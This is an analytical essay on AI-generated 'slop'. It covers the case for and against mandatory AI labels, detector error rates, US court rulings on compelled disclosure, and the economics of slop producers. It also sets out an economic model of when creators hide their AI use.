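In *Read this AI slop*, the Dutch technology news site IO+ says that readers dismiss the articles it credits to an AI author, "Laio", as slop before reading them, even though a person reviews every article. IO+ considers the disclosure a legal obligation, but the AI Act's exemption for reviewed text could cover its articles. If so, readers are dismissing them because of a label that the law doesn't require.

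Other creators avoid the disadvantages of disclosure by keeping quiet. LeeYouk and Karahalios interviewed two creators before they designed their system. One makes an Instagram magazine about finance and had used AI to extend pictures to fit the layout. They didn't disclose the edits for fear that viewers would assume the whole post was AI-generated and scroll on. The other described a backlash against an animator who had used AI only to calibrate colours.

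Giving up AI to avoid the label would be harder for some people than for others. The Polish engineer may not be able to write a publishable report in English without it. In China, a creator with a speech impairment who narrates videos in a synthetic voice would have to declare that voice. People react better to some explanations for using AI than to others, so audiences might be kinder to these creators if they knew the reason, but a two-word label is too short to give it.

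Requiring disclosure also burdens people who never used AI, because they can be falsely accused. According to the Substack executive's essay, a 2023 study found that seven detectors flagged original writing by non-native English speakers as AI-generated 61 percent of the time. Detectors have improved a great deal since then, and the best are up to 98 percent accurate, according to the essay. That is still not accurate enough to justify accusing people in public. If a writing competition had 1,000 entries, 50 of them AI-written, a detector that was right 98 percent of the time about both kinds would flag 49 AI entries and 19 human ones, so 28 percent of the accused writers would be innocent.

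Prize juries already face this problem. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review days after the award because a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), which describes the case, tested detectors on documents whose share of AI text was known. The detectors missed some fully AI-generated documents and flagged some that were mostly human, and different detectors made different mistakes. In African Tech Roundup's *The badge says fully human*, a journalist recounts using four AI tools on an article that Substack's scanner then rated as fully human.

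Platforms can mislabel content even when they don't use an AI detector. Sekwenz cites a study of TikTok's COVID-19 warnings in which 37.3 percent of the videos examined carried a warning despite containing benign information, and 7.7 percent were harmful or misleading but had no warning. The error rate for AI labels may differ, but Sekwenz argues that users whose posts are wrongly labelled could lose reach or have authentic posts removed, so they need an explanation and a way to appeal.

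Mike Masnick, writing in August 2026 on Techdirt's *deepfakes* page, thinks watermarks will make accusations of AI use worse. He argues that watermarks reduce every use of AI to a yes or a no, and give people who are hostile to all AI use a tool for attacking those who use it reasonably. He also thinks deepfakes have done much less harm than lawmakers feared, because people have usually spotted them. That seems too optimistic given the millions of views that unlabelled AI pictures have had, but his worry about accusations doesn't depend on that claim.

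Supporters of disclosure can reply that some of the penalty is fair, because readers who value human effort are entitled to like a post less when they learn how little went into it. The penalty is unfair when readers wrongly assume that AI did everything, but a fuller notice, such as "translated by AI and checked by the author", could correct this. Supporters can also say that makers benefit from not disclosing AI use only because platforms enforce their rules poorly. If every AI post carried a label, honest makers would be at no disadvantage against slop producers.

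But stricter enforcement means relying more on detectors, and so accusing more innocent people. The Substack executive proposes showing the detector's result privately to the writer before publication. A wrong result would then do little damage, because the writer knows whether they used AI. This would help a careful writer whose prose has started to sound mechanical, but a slop producer would ignore the result and publish anyway.

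### Compelled speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from being made to speak as well as from censorship. Its application to AI labels goes as follows:

1. A disclosure law forces speakers to include a message they would rather leave out.
2. Outside commerce, such a law must normally pass strict scrutiny, which means that the government needs a compelling reason and must use the least restrictive means.
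3. Governments have less restrictive ways to deal with misleading AI content, including existing laws on fraud and defamation and replies from other speakers.

Therefore most compulsory AI labels are unconstitutional.

Courts have accepted much of this reasoning in cases about elections. California passed AB 2839 in 2024 after a row over a parody advertisement in which Christopher Kohls used an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. The law let anyone who received "materially deceptive" election media sue for damages. It allowed satire only with a notice that the content had been manipulated. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck the law down.

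Mendez agreed that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes. But the law covered only fakes that might harm a candidate or undermine confidence in the result, so a flattering fake was legal. California also hadn't shown that it had explored other remedies. Mendez also found the notice required on satire unconstitutional, because at the required size it would have filled the whole screen in many videos. He wrote that a compulsory disclaimer on parody "would kill the joke". California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where the plaintiffs set out their case in Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees* (2026).

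Mendez also struck down a companion law, AB 2655, which placed duties on large platforms. According to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*, he relied on federal rules that protect platforms and declined to rule on free speech. His decision therefore does little to settle whether a state may make creators label their own work.

Other states have lost similar cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) reports that Judge Shanlyn Park held Hawaii's law unconstitutional in January. Park found that the required disclaimer would alter the content and intended effect of the plaintiffs' speech. In September 2026 a federal judge in Montana ruled more narrowly, stopping the state from enforcing its disclosure rule for deepfake campaign material against one former lawmaker and his political action committee (O'Neil,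 *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit*, 2026).

There is some evidence that labels don't spoil satire. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, told the EU's experts about a study in which labels on AI parody videos helped viewers understand the joke and enjoy it more. This weakens the practical objection but probably not the legal one, since American courts presume that speakers know best what they want to say, and a satirist is free to prefer the joke without a label even if viewers would enjoy it less.

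The stronger reply comes from commercial speech law. Under the *Zauderer* standard, named after a 1985 Supreme Court case, a government may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its goods or services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. *N.Y. Federal Court Upholds "Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act"* describes how a New York law on algorithmic pricing survived a challenge in 2025.

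Two rulings from 2026 apply similar reasoning to technology companies. In March a federal judge refused to block a California law that makes AI developers describe their training data. The judge thought the law likely compelled only commercial speech, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Elon Musk's xAI, which brought the suit, has appealed, and the judge cautioned that it had "a distinct possibility" of winning in the end, according to LawAI. In August a New York court ruled that X must disclose its content moderation policies. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Court Says X Must Disclose Its Content Moderation Policies* (2026) quotes the court's view that the First Amendment typically allows governments to make businesses "speak truthfully about their offerings". The Ninth Circuit had sided with X against a similar California law in 2024, so the courts don't yet agree on how far this reasoning extends.

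On this reasoning, New York's rule on synthetic performers looks fairly safe because it covers only advertisements. A rule requiring shops to list a book as AI-generated might also survive, if "AI-generated" is clear enough to count as factual. But American courts don't treat a film or a newspaper as commercial speech just because it is sold. AI cartoons of monkeys probably have the same protection as other cartoons, even if the channel's owner cares only about the advertising money. News has strong protection too. AEI's *Constitutional Complications with Compelling Journalists to Disclose GenAI Use* quotes Spence Purnell of the R Street Institute, a think tank, who believes a bill requiring journalists to disclose AI use is on "constitutionally treacherous" ground.

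### The value of slop

The last objection is that slop isn't worthless, and that a label treats it as if it were:

1. Some people enjoy slop, and some use it to express themselves.
2. An AI label invites others to look down on it.
3. The law shouldn't discourage harmless pleasures.

Therefore slop should not need a label.

Kommers and colleagues provide the evidence for the first premise. They compare slop to Norman Rockwell's paintings and to the popular tunes of Tin Pan Alley. The critic Clement Greenberg condemned those tunes as kitsch in 1939, but Americans now honour them as part of the Great American Songbook. Cheap AI tools also let people make things that matter to hardly anyone else, such as a picture of themselves walking on the moon. Kommers and colleagues think someone might use such a picture to convey a state of mind.

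Kommers and colleagues make this argument for taking slop seriously, but they don't use it to oppose labels. They also say that a dictator can use slop to produce propaganda, so slop can serve a purpose without doing good. The person in the moon picture and their friends already know that it isn't real, so they would lose nothing if it were labelled. One viewer whom LeeYouk and Karahalios interviewed enjoyed playful, obviously synthetic videos but also worried about artists' livelihoods.

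It is harder to decide whether realistic but trivial content should be labelled. The University of Kent's *AI-generated content, trust and authorship* asks whether people should worry if they can't tell whether a video of kittens squeezing into small spaces is AI-generated. A label might spoil the video for someone who enjoys it because they believe the kittens are real. Supporters of labelling would answer that this enjoyment rests on a mistake. Measuring enjoyment can't settle the question, because the two sides disagree about whether enjoyment based on a false belief is worth protecting.

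### What a narrower rule would solve

A disclosure law could apply only to people who publish for money, and require labels only on realistic AI images, sound and video that could mislead, and on AI text that nobody had checked. Article 50(4) of the AI Act is already close to this, although its text rule covers only text on matters of public interest.

Such a law would largely answer the complaint that labels have the wrong target, which otherwise applies even to voluntary ones. Readers who know that nobody checked an article can better judge its likely quality, and viewers who know that a realistic scene is synthetic can better judge whether it happened. The law would also leave openly artificial slop alone, so fans of that content would have little to complain about, though the kitten video would still need a label if its maker earned money from it.

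The difficulty of drawing a line is mainly an objection to legal duties and other fixed rules, because someone who volunteers a disclosure can describe in a sentence what the AI did without deciding whether it crosses a threshold. A narrower law would spare the nurse, the engineer and the gardener, but an authority would have to find out whether anyone had checked a suspicious article. Careful writers would avoid the label penalty but could still face false accusations, and an accuser might also report them for breaking the law.

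The compelled speech objection applies only to government rules, because the First Amendment restrains governments, not private companies. YouTube could require American creators to label every AI cartoon without having to pass strict scrutiny. For governments, narrowing a law can make the objection stronger. Lawmakers in California and Hawaii concentrated on election deepfakes because those seemed the most dangerous, but this made their laws easier to attack as rules about the content of political speech. A law limited to advertisements would be safer in court but would miss most slop.

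## Who makes AI slop, and how does it pay?

Reporters and researchers who have tracked down the makers of AI slop have mostly found people working alone or in small groups, often at home and alongside another job. Most want to earn money, and few are advertisers or political campaigners. Some give little thought to what they post.

### The producers

Tang and Wikström, media researchers at Queensland University of Technology, interviewed people who make AI videos in China. One of them, Xiaonan, started an "AI side job" after an internet company laid him off. He runs six TikTok accounts with more than 100,000 followers each, and he told viewers of a live-streamed tutorial that TikTok had paid him over US$5,500 in one month. Many people who take his course are housewives, students or unemployed. Other creators also drive for Uber or sell goods in the street. A stay-at-home mother preferred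 making videos to delivering food because she could do it on her phone at any hour and it cost her almost nothing.

Xiaonan says he earns from the "productivity gap" by producing far more than people who don't use AI. One way is to mute a video that is already popular on Douyin, TikTok's sister app in mainland China, then add AI narration in French, Indonesian or Swedish and post it on TikTok. Some creators run dozens of accounts, each aimed at viewers in a different country.

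The same researchers later published a longer study with two colleagues, based on fieldwork between 2023 and 2025. *Behind "AI slop"* (2026), a summary by Australia's ADM+S research centre, reports that a typical creator could make more than 50 videos a week, and that some said they earned between 2,700 and 7,000 Australian dollars a month.

Slop producers also work in rich countries. *Making cash off 'AI slop'* (Harwell, 2025), a Washington Post article, describes Luis Talavera, a loan officer in Idaho whose fake video of an old man talking about soiling himself went viral. Talavera made 91 more videos within two weeks and says TikTok pays him about $5,000 a month. But the journalist Max Read, cited in The Decoder's *One in five YouTube Shorts shown to new users is AI-generated slop*, thinks most producers live in middle-income countries such as India, Kenya, Brazil and Vietnam, where YouTube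 can pay more than the median wage.

Producers don't need to understand their audience, or even their own videos. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The devout Muslim making a living from Islamophobic AI slop* (2026) is about a man in Pakistan who ran Britain Today, a Facebook page with 192,000 followers, and said he earned around $1,500 a month from it. He also runs accounts that share verses of the Quran. One of his Britain Today videos, which got about 400,000 views on Facebook and Instagram, showed the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, in Islamic dress, insulting Muslim immigrants. The man told the reporters that his English was poor and he hadn't looked at what the videos said. They doubted that he could have missed all the visual clues, but a tutorial he sent them makes his account somewhat more plausible. It shows a creator asking Google's chatbot for trending news, pasting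 the summary into a video editor that turns it into a film, and having ChatGPT make the thumbnail.

### Finding a format

AI makes content so cheap to produce that creators can afford for most of it to fail. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, a 2025 paper, describes creators who mass-produce content in the hope that a few pieces will go viral. Jason Koebler, co-founder of the technology news site 404 Media, told NPR (2025) that they aim to "win the algorithmic lottery".

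The creators in the Chinese study also try to improve their odds by looking for videos that have already gone viral, working out a formula, testing it and then using it to produce videos in bulk. They drop the formula when viewers lose interest.

Thomas's *Inside the Economy of AI Spammers Getting Rich By Exploiting Disasters* follows an Instagram account called FutureRiderUS during the Los Angeles fires of January 2025. Its videos of a motorcycle in futuristic landscapes usually got 20,000 to 30,000 views. A fake video of the Hollywood sign in flames got a million, and one of firefighters rescuing baby animals got 23 million. When interest in the firefighters slowed, the account showed animals fleeing on their own, and then a bleeding swan with no fire in sight. As talk of a ceasefire in Gaza spread, it tried a collage about Palestine, which had fewer than 10,000 views after nearly a day,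 and a few hours later it showed a bear eating honey.

### Where the money comes from

Platforms pay creators for popular posts, usually out of advertising income. Influencers told Thomas that Instagram was paying roughly $100 to $120 per million views. The most popular posts FutureRiderUS made in about 24 hours drew 94 million views. At that rate, those views would be worth $9,400 to $11,300 if all of them qualified for payment.

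Platforms set conditions for joining their payment schemes. Li and Banks report that in August 2026 TikTok's main programme required at least 100,000 views in the previous 30 days. Meta's programme is open by invitation, according to the BBC. The BBC investigated Pakistani creators who post invented pictures of Holocaust victims on Facebook. Some history pages that use the Holocaust as a topic were posting more than 50 times a day.

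Rates depend heavily on where the viewers live, which gives someone in Pakistan a good reason to run a page about Britain. Fazal Rahman, a Pakistani creator who works in the same Facebook groups but says he makes no Holocaust images, told the BBC that a Western view was worth eight times as much as an Asian one. Weedon and colleagues cite reported YouTube advertising rates of about $1 per 1,000 views in Pakistan and $5 to $7 in the United States.

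Koebler's *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From*, in 404 Media, found that Facebook was paying creators in India, Vietnam and the Philippines for bizarre AI images. In one Hindi tutorial, the instructor Gyan Abhishek points to a picture of a man being eaten by bugs. He says that Facebook pays $100 per 1,000 likes and that the picture, with 700 likes, must have earned $100. Another YouTuber, whom Futurism quotes from the same investigation, puts the rate at $3 to $10 per 1,000 likes, which would mean the picture earned between $2 and $7.

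Other producers make money from advertising on their own websites. The French journalist Jean-Marc Manach has identified more than 8,300 AI-generated fake news sites in French, according to Weedon and colleagues. Their operators try to get articles into Google Discover, a personalised feed on phones, which has shown millions of people invented stories, such as one about the abolition of French banknotes. They can earn thousands of euros a day through Google's advertising service. The business is older than generative AI. *After One-Click Video*, an October 2026 paper, describes a listed company that was already choosing topics by advertising price and producing cheap articles from templates more than ten years ago.

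Producers also sell lessons and tools to other producers. Adele, a student in Florida, showed Harwell that one video of a fake influencer eating glass fruit had earned her $886 in four days. About 70 people also subscribe to her "AI Viral Club" at $29 each, a total of about $2,030 a month whether or not her videos do well. FutureRiderUS sells a guide for $19.99, about as much as it would earn from 180,000 Instagram views. Thomas bought the guide and received a ten-page document, apparently written by ChatGPT, and a seven-minute screen recording. The advice was to copy whatever is trending, spend no more than 30 minutes on a video and post several times a day. 404 Media found in 2024 that other sellers offer templates, ready-made TikTok accounts and help with getting money out of the platforms.

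Facebook pages can be bought or rented. A newcomer who buys one gets its followers at once and may qualify for payments sooner. The BBC found pages that had built their audiences by posing as American fire departments, businesses and influencers before they began posting AI slop about the Holocaust. This trade may explain some of the sudden name changes among the pages in the Stanford study.

Finally, slop can make money by sending people elsewhere. A South Korean channel about pets defeating wild animals appears to link to a shop that pays for referrals. Other creators use AI videos to sell dubious health supplements. Weedon and colleagues report that spam networks behind pictures like Shrimp Jesus later sent people to scam websites. This income is the hardest to measure because scammers don't publicize their earnings.

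### The French coup video

In December 2025 a 17-year-old in Burkina Faso posted an AI-generated news report of a military coup in France. It drew more than 12 million views, though Nichol's *African leader fooled by fake report of French 'coup'* puts the figure at over 16 million. An African president contacted Emmanuel Macron to ask about it. Macron said Facebook had refused to take the video down because it didn't break the rules.

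The video earned its maker seven euros. He told AFP, in an interview published in Arab News as *Burkinabe teen behind viral French 'coup' video has no regrets* (2025), that Facebook was not yet paying him for his page. TikTok doesn't normally pay creators in Africa, but he had found a way around that and made a little money there. At the rate Thomas heard for Instagram, 12 million views would have earned at least $1,200.

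He had arrived at fake news by trial and error. Weedon and colleagues describe his earlier videos of a man turning into a snake and lions attacking people in Paris. His best payout, around ten euros, had come from a clip of a futuristic haircutting machine. He first made a video of a fake coup in Benin, then reused the format for France. He made everything on his phone with OpenAI's video model, Sora 2.

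The coup video earned the boy less than a single hour of the AI video coaching it advertised, for which he charged 7,000 CFA francs, about ten euros. At least five people contacted him within about a week. He said he wanted financial independence, but also that he had made the video "to scare people" and was angry at how French media covered his region. So his motives were not entirely commercial, although nothing in his earlier videos suggests much interest in French politics.

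### One operator's sums

An operator can make a profit even if nearly all their videos fail. The table covers one person's 30-day month, first with American viewers and then with Pakistani ones. It assumes that every view comes with an ad.

| Item | US viewers | Pakistani viewers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos a month | 210 | 210 | Seven a day, close to the ADM+S Centre's figure of over 50 a week |
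| Cost per video | $7.50 | $7.50 | What one creator told Harwell that a ten-second clip costs |
| Advertisers pay per 1,000 views | $6 | $1 | Rates in Weedon and colleagues, using the middle of the US range |
| Operator's share | Half | Half | Assumed |
| Views of a successful video | 100,000 | 100,000 | Low end of what the ADM+S Centre gives for successful clips |
| Views of every other video | None | None | Assumed |
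| Income from one success | $300 | $50 | Calculated |
| Successes needed to cover costs of $1,575 | 6 | 32 | Calculated |
| Successes needed to clear $1,500 | 11 | 62 | Calculated |

To make as much as the man behind Britain Today said he did, the operator needs 11 of the 210 videos to succeed with American viewers, but almost a third of them with Pakistani viewers. Making seven videos a day, at seven to 30 minutes each, takes between 50 minutes and three and a half hours. That is realistic for a side job, since the small creators Tang interviewed typically spent two to three hours a night.

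The result depends most on the cost per video and the pay per view. If the operator uses free tools, five successes with American viewers are enough to make $1,500. But at the Instagram rate of about $110 per million views, a video with 100,000 views earns only $11, and the operator in the table would need 144 successes out of 210 to cover costs. Making $1,500 after costs would take about 28 million views a month, but 210 videos with 100,000 views each would bring only 21 million. A single very popular video could make up the difference, since FutureRiderUS's most popular one got 45 million views.

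The creator who gave Harwell the $7.50 figure, a man in Phoenix who uses the name Infinite Unreality, budgets about $100 a day for AI fees. He seems to be the person who told the Post that a video of a kangaroo at an airport had gone viral and that he had made $15,000 in commissions in three months. If so, and if he spent his whole budget every day, he would have spent about $9,000 of that on fees.

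Some kinds of video have since become cheaper to make. *After One-Click Video* describes a method that spread after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. The model writes a program that draws an animated explainer frame by frame, so the creator doesn't have to pay for a video generator. Tutorials soon appeared on every platform. The paper comes from a team that has made professional short videos for over a decade and can now make three to five a day, with a person checking each one. Checking is now a large part of that team's work, and slop producers can skip it.

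### How much slop earns overall

The best-known estimate comes from Kapwing, a company that makes AI-powered video tools. In 2025 it looked at the top 100 trending YouTube channels in every country. According to The Guardian's *More than 20% of videos shown to new YouTube users*, 278 of these 15,000 channels contained only AI slop. Together they had more than 63 billion views and 221 million subscribers, and made an estimated $117 million a year.

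The view counts are fairly reliable, but the revenue estimates are not. Kapwing's *AI Slop Report* took the midpoint of each channel's earnings range on Social Blade, a statistics website that multiplies views by an average rate. The Indian channel Bandar Apna Dost, which shows a realistic monkey in human situations, has 2.07 billion views and an estimated income of $4.25 million a year. The South Korean pet channel has 2.02 billion views and an estimated income of about $4.04 million. Both estimates come to roughly $2 per 1,000 views, although actual rates vary several-fold between countries. At Thomas's Instagram rate, Bandar Apna Dost's views would have been worth between $207,000 and $248,000, about a twentieth of Kapwing's estimate.

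Kapwing also qualifies its estimate with "if they're monetizing", because outsiders can't see whether YouTube pays a channel. The estimate leaves out income from referrals and lessons and doesn't subtract costs. It covers only the most popular channels on one platform, so it doesn't measure what the whole industry makes.

Newer figures measure how much slop there is, not how much money it makes. In May 2026 Kapwing opened a new TikTok account and classed 294 of the first 500 videos, or 59 percent, as AI slop. The same test on YouTube the year before had found 104 AI-generated videos, or 21 percent. A single new account is a small sample. Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report* also covers 10,742 videos under popular hashtags, where the share of slop was 57.4 percent for children's videos and 1.3 percent for fashion. This gap suggests that producers favour categories where AI cartoons can easily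 replace people.

Making more slop doesn't necessarily bring in more income. *The Economy Has Spoken* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that CGTrader, a marketplace for 3D models, is filling up with AI-generated items that hardly anyone buys. A marketplace pays only when somebody buys an item, whereas a video feed can pay for a few seconds of attention.

Individual incomes vary enormously. The Burkinabe teenager made seven euros from his most famous video. Rahman thinks a Facebook page with 300,000 followers and Western viewers can make $1,000 a month. A creator in Mississippi says he makes more than $10,000 a month from fictional posts designed to provoke outrage (Michelle, 2026, *Content Creator's AI-Generated Facebook Posts Rake In $10K-Plus A Month*). Even among the 278 channels in Kapwing's survey, the top ten earn an estimated $33.6 million, or 29 percent of the total.

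The typical producer probably earns much less than these examples suggest. Journalists find producers through viral videos, and people who sell lessons have a reason to exaggerate. Someone who made 200 videos and earned nothing is unlikely to appear in either group. A creator with 90,000 views in a month falls below TikTok's threshold and gets nothing from its main programme. The BBC couldn't verify any creator's earnings. One Pakistani account posted screenshots and claimed $20,000 in income, and another of its posts appeared to show 1.2 billion views in four months. If both figures are genuine and cover the same posts, the account made about $17 per million views, far below even the Instagram rate.

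### What platforms gain and lose

Platforms make money when people keep scrolling, because they can show more advertisements. Slop gives them a constant supply of new posts without any production costs. Facebook wasn't paying the Burkinabe teenager for his page, so it could keep any advertising income from the coup video. TikTok advises creators to share "fresh and diverse content" that "doesn't require a big production budget". Tang and Wikström think this advice helps explain why repetitive AI videos do well there.

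Some platforms also provide tools for making AI content. YouTube has built Google's video generator, Veo 3, into Shorts, its feed of short videos. Meta has released Vibes, a feed of only AI-generated videos. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presents AI content as the next stage of social media, after posts by friends and influencers. When Koebler's investigation came out, Meta told reporters that it encourages creators to use AI tools to make "high-quality content", according to Sherwood News. Facebook's vice president of product has said that Facebook treats slop the same as content made by people.

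But slop also costs platforms money. Spotify has removed 75 million "spammy" AI tracks. Meta deleted Britain Today only after reporters flagged it, and Futurism partly blames moderator layoffs for the company's difficulty with slop. Kapwing reports that YouTube worries about advertisers who don't want their brands next to slop. YouTube will not pay for some AI videos (McClure, 2026, *YouTube explains its AI slop policy*). Users may eventually leave if they find too little worth watching, but a platform that cuts back on slop loses advertising income immediately.

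OpenAI found that AI videos were much harder to sell on their own. Its Sora app let people generate short videos and watch other people's, with nothing else in the feed. According to Weedon and colleagues, the app peaked at around a million users worldwide and then fell below 500,000, while costing about $1 million a day to run. That is more than $2 a day for each remaining user. In March 2026, six months after releasing the app, OpenAI announced that it would close it, which also ended a $1 billion partnership with Disney.

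Slop makers and AI companies pay most of the cost of generating the slop on Facebook and YouTube, but OpenAI had to pay for Sora's videos itself. Some of those videos also ended up on other platforms. The coup video, for example, was made with OpenAI's model but drew its audience on Facebook.

Weedon and colleagues conclude that AI videos seem to do well when platforms mix them with people's posts, and badly as a separate product. The figures fit that conclusion, but one expensive app is weak evidence about demand. They also suggest that OpenAI may have closed Sora partly to protect its reputation, because Americans were becoming more hostile to AI and the app had become an obvious target.

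## Why would a slop producer leave the label off?

Slop producers depend on views, and an AI label can reduce them, which gives producers a reason to leave it off. Doing so is risky, because platforms may punish producers they catch and viewers who feel tricked may stop watching. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) uses a mathematical model to compare these risks with the gain from concealment.

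### The producer's choice

The model concerns a creator who has used AI on a platform that requires disclosure. Five quantities determine whether it pays to obey:

- *v* is the quality of the AI content, on a scale where a handmade post scores 1. The model assumes that better posts hold more attention and earn more, so *v* also stands for what the post earns if nobody knows that AI made it.
- *f* is the fraction of that value left when viewers see an AI label.
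- *β* is the chance that the platform detects the AI.
- *k* is the fraction of the remaining value left when viewers also learn that the creator hid the AI use. The lower *k* is, the more trust the creator loses.
- *p* is the platform's penalty for concealment, such as lower reach or lost payments, in the same units as *v*.

A creator who discloses earns *fv*. A creator who conceals earns, on average,

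*β(fkv − p) + (1 − β)v*

If a creator leaves the label off and the platform detects the AI, viewers value the post less, both because it is AI-made and because the creator concealed that, and the creator pays a penalty. If the platform doesn't detect it, the post passes as human-made and keeps its full value. The platform takes the same percentage commission either way, and the post costs the same to make with or without a label, so neither affects which choice earns more.

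Suppose an AI video is as engaging as a handmade one (*v* = 1), a label halves its value (*f* = 0.5), and getting caught reduces it by a further fifth (*k* = 0.8). Disclosing earns 0.5. If the platform detects 60 percent of concealed AI and imposes no penalty, concealing earns 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1, or 0.64. Disclosure becomes the better choice if the penalty for getting caught is above about 0.23. If the platform detects only 33 percent, concealing earns about 0.80 without a penalty, and the penalty must be above about 0.92.

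That larger penalty is more than twice the 0.4 that the video still earns after detection. A platform could not deter this producer just by ending payments for the video. It would also have to take something else, such as payments for earlier videos or the account itself. If the platform can take only the video's income, concealing earns *(1 − β)v*. That is more than the *fv* earned by labelling whenever the chance of detection is smaller than the share of value a label removes, so here the platform would have to catch more than half of concealed AI.

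Wu and colleagues assume a detector that does better than chance, so their model doesn't cover a detection rate of 33 percent. A platform that relies on metadata could easily do that badly, because files can lose their metadata before the platform checks them.

The value of 0.5 for *f* is only an illustration. Known AI posts on TikTok got about 7 percent less engagement, which would put *f* at about 0.93. The loss probably grows with the amount of AI. *How to Disclose?* (2026) studied a crowdfunding platform that began requiring AI disclosure, and found that disclosing lowered a project's chance of success, particularly when its creators revealed heavy AI use. Disclosing partial use lowered it less, apparently because the human part reassured backers, but a slop producer usually has no human part to mention.

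The loss also depends on what the audience wants. A fake news report of a coup loses nearly all its value when labelled, so its *f* is close to 0, while a cartoon like Ballerina Cappuccina loses hardly anything.

With *f* at 0.93 and *k* at 0.8, disclosing earns 0.93 and concealing earns about 0.92, so disclosing is the better choice even if the platform detects only 33 percent and never punishes anyone. On these figures, the average AI creator on TikTok would label without any threat of punishment, because a label reduces earnings only a little and a loss of trust reduces them more. This assumes the creator has some trust to lose.

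### Producers with no reputation

*Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (2026), an analysis of reviews on the online games shop Steam, cites research which found that people lose more trust in someone when a third party exposes their AI use than when they disclose it themselves. This is some evidence for a *k* below 1 for a games studio or a known influencer. But viewers often don't know who posted a video in their recommendation feed. If the platform later labels it, they may think less of the video, but they had no trust in its maker to lose.

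Wu and colleagues assume that *k* is always below 1. Setting it to 1 goes beyond their model, and describes a producer whose audience doesn't care, or never learns, that the producer hid anything. The advantage of concealing over disclosing then becomes *(1 − β)(1 − f)v − βp*. Without a penalty, the producer does better by concealing whenever detection is imperfect and a label would reduce its payoff at all. The table gives the penalty above which the producer does better by disclosing, with *v* set to 1.

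| Value left after a label (*f*) | Trust left after detection (*k*) | Penalty needed at 60 percent detection | Penalty needed at 33 percent detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.23 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 | 1.02 |
| 0.93 | 0.8 | None | None |
| 0.93 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

When a label is expensive, the producer's reputation makes only a modest difference to the penalty a platform needs. When a label is cheap, reputation determines whether the producer discloses, with known creators doing so voluntarily and anonymous ones concealing. But at 33 percent detection, with *f* at 0.93, concealing brings the anonymous producer only about 5 percent more than disclosing. A producer might not work that out, and may leave the box empty simply because ticking it brings no benefit.

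The model also gives each creator a single post, so it leaves out the future income lost to a ban, which ought to favour disclosure. Someone who posts seven videos a day from one account, and needs a week to replace that account after a ban, loses the income from 49 average videos. If every detection led to a ban, a detection rate of just over 1 percent would make disclosure more profitable, even with *k* at 1 and *f* at 0.5. Producers with established accounts therefore have a lot to lose if a platform carries out the bans it threatens.

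Slop producers have much less to fear from penalties if they can spread the risk across several accounts. A penalty can't cost a producer more than the account is worth, and a new account with no followers and no income is worth almost nothing. Xiaonan, the Chinese producer with six TikTok accounts, would still have five after a ban on one. Others can buy or rent a Facebook page that already has an audience. The model doesn't allow for any of this, because it gives every creator one identity and no way to start again.

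The timing of detection also matters. FutureRiderUS drew tens of millions of views in about a day. If the platform detects a video like that after a week, most of its viewers have already watched it, and the producer may have earned nearly all the money it will bring in. For slop that goes viral quickly, *β* should be the chance of detection before the views arrive, which is lower than the chance that the video is ever detected.

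### What the platform gains from a rule

The platform chooses the penalty, so producers' behaviour also depends on what the platform wants. Wu and colleagues assume it wants the largest possible commission. Then a disclosure rule is profitable for it only when AI content is moderately good and moderately cheap to make. If AI content is poor, the rule mostly discourages creators from using AI and adds little engagement. If it is very good, labels reduce the value of posts that would have earned the platform a lot of money. When quality is in between, the rule drives creators whose audiences most dislike AI back to handmade work, which those audiences prefer.

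The paper's charts use a commission of 30 percent, a cost of 0.5 for a handmade post, a *β* of 0.6 and a *k* of 0.8. With those values, if AI content is as good as handmade content and costs 70 percent less, and *f* varies evenly from 0 to 1 among creators, five in six creators use AI when there is no disclosure rule and only the platform's detector adds labels. With the rule and the most profitable penalty, again 0.23, half of creators use AI and all of those disclose it. The platform earns about 11 percent more than without the rule, while creators together earn about 17 percent less. Wu and colleagues prove that creators as a group always lose from a disclosure rule, even where the platform gains.

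The rule works in this example because a third of all creators go back to making things by hand, which is an odd thing to expect of slop producers. The model assumes that every creator can make an equally good handmade post at the same cost, but a delivery driver who assembles videos on a phone after a shift probably can't. That person's alternatives to disclosing are to conceal the AI use or stop posting.

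As AI content improves, the platform's most profitable penalty eventually falls to zero, because by then nearly everyone uses AI and punishing them only reduces the value of the platform's content. With the paper's parameter values and nearly free AI, this happens once AI posts earn about 26 percent more than handmade ones. Whenever the most profitable penalty is zero, the platform would earn more without any disclosure rule. So if a law, advertisers or public opinion obliges the platform to keep the rule, it profits most by not enforcing it. Better detection doesn't help, because it lowers the platform's profit once AI content is valuable enough.

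This is a possible explanation for rules that platforms announce and then hardly apply, but the model leaves out reasons for a platform to be stricter. In the model, viewers never tire of AI content and leave, and advertisers never object to appearing next to slop. The model also treats quality and engagement as the same thing, so a video of a cat's love affair that millions of people watch counts as high quality. Wu and colleagues find that a disclosure rule raises overall quality when AI does worse than people and lowers it when AI does better, but this finding can't settle whether a rule would improve a feed in any sense other than engagement.

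### Why viewers don't take silence as an admission

So far, an unlabelled AI post has kept its full value until the platform detected it. Economists have a well-known argument that this shouldn't happen, because sensible viewers would treat a missing label as a bad sign.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the argument with boxes of apples. A box can hold up to 100 apples, and buyers know the seller has counted them. If the seller doesn't mention the number, buyers can conclude the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have gained by saying "at least three". By the same reasoning, buyers can conclude that a seller who says "at least six" has exactly six. Buyers assume the worst that fits the seller's words, so the seller does best by giving the true number.

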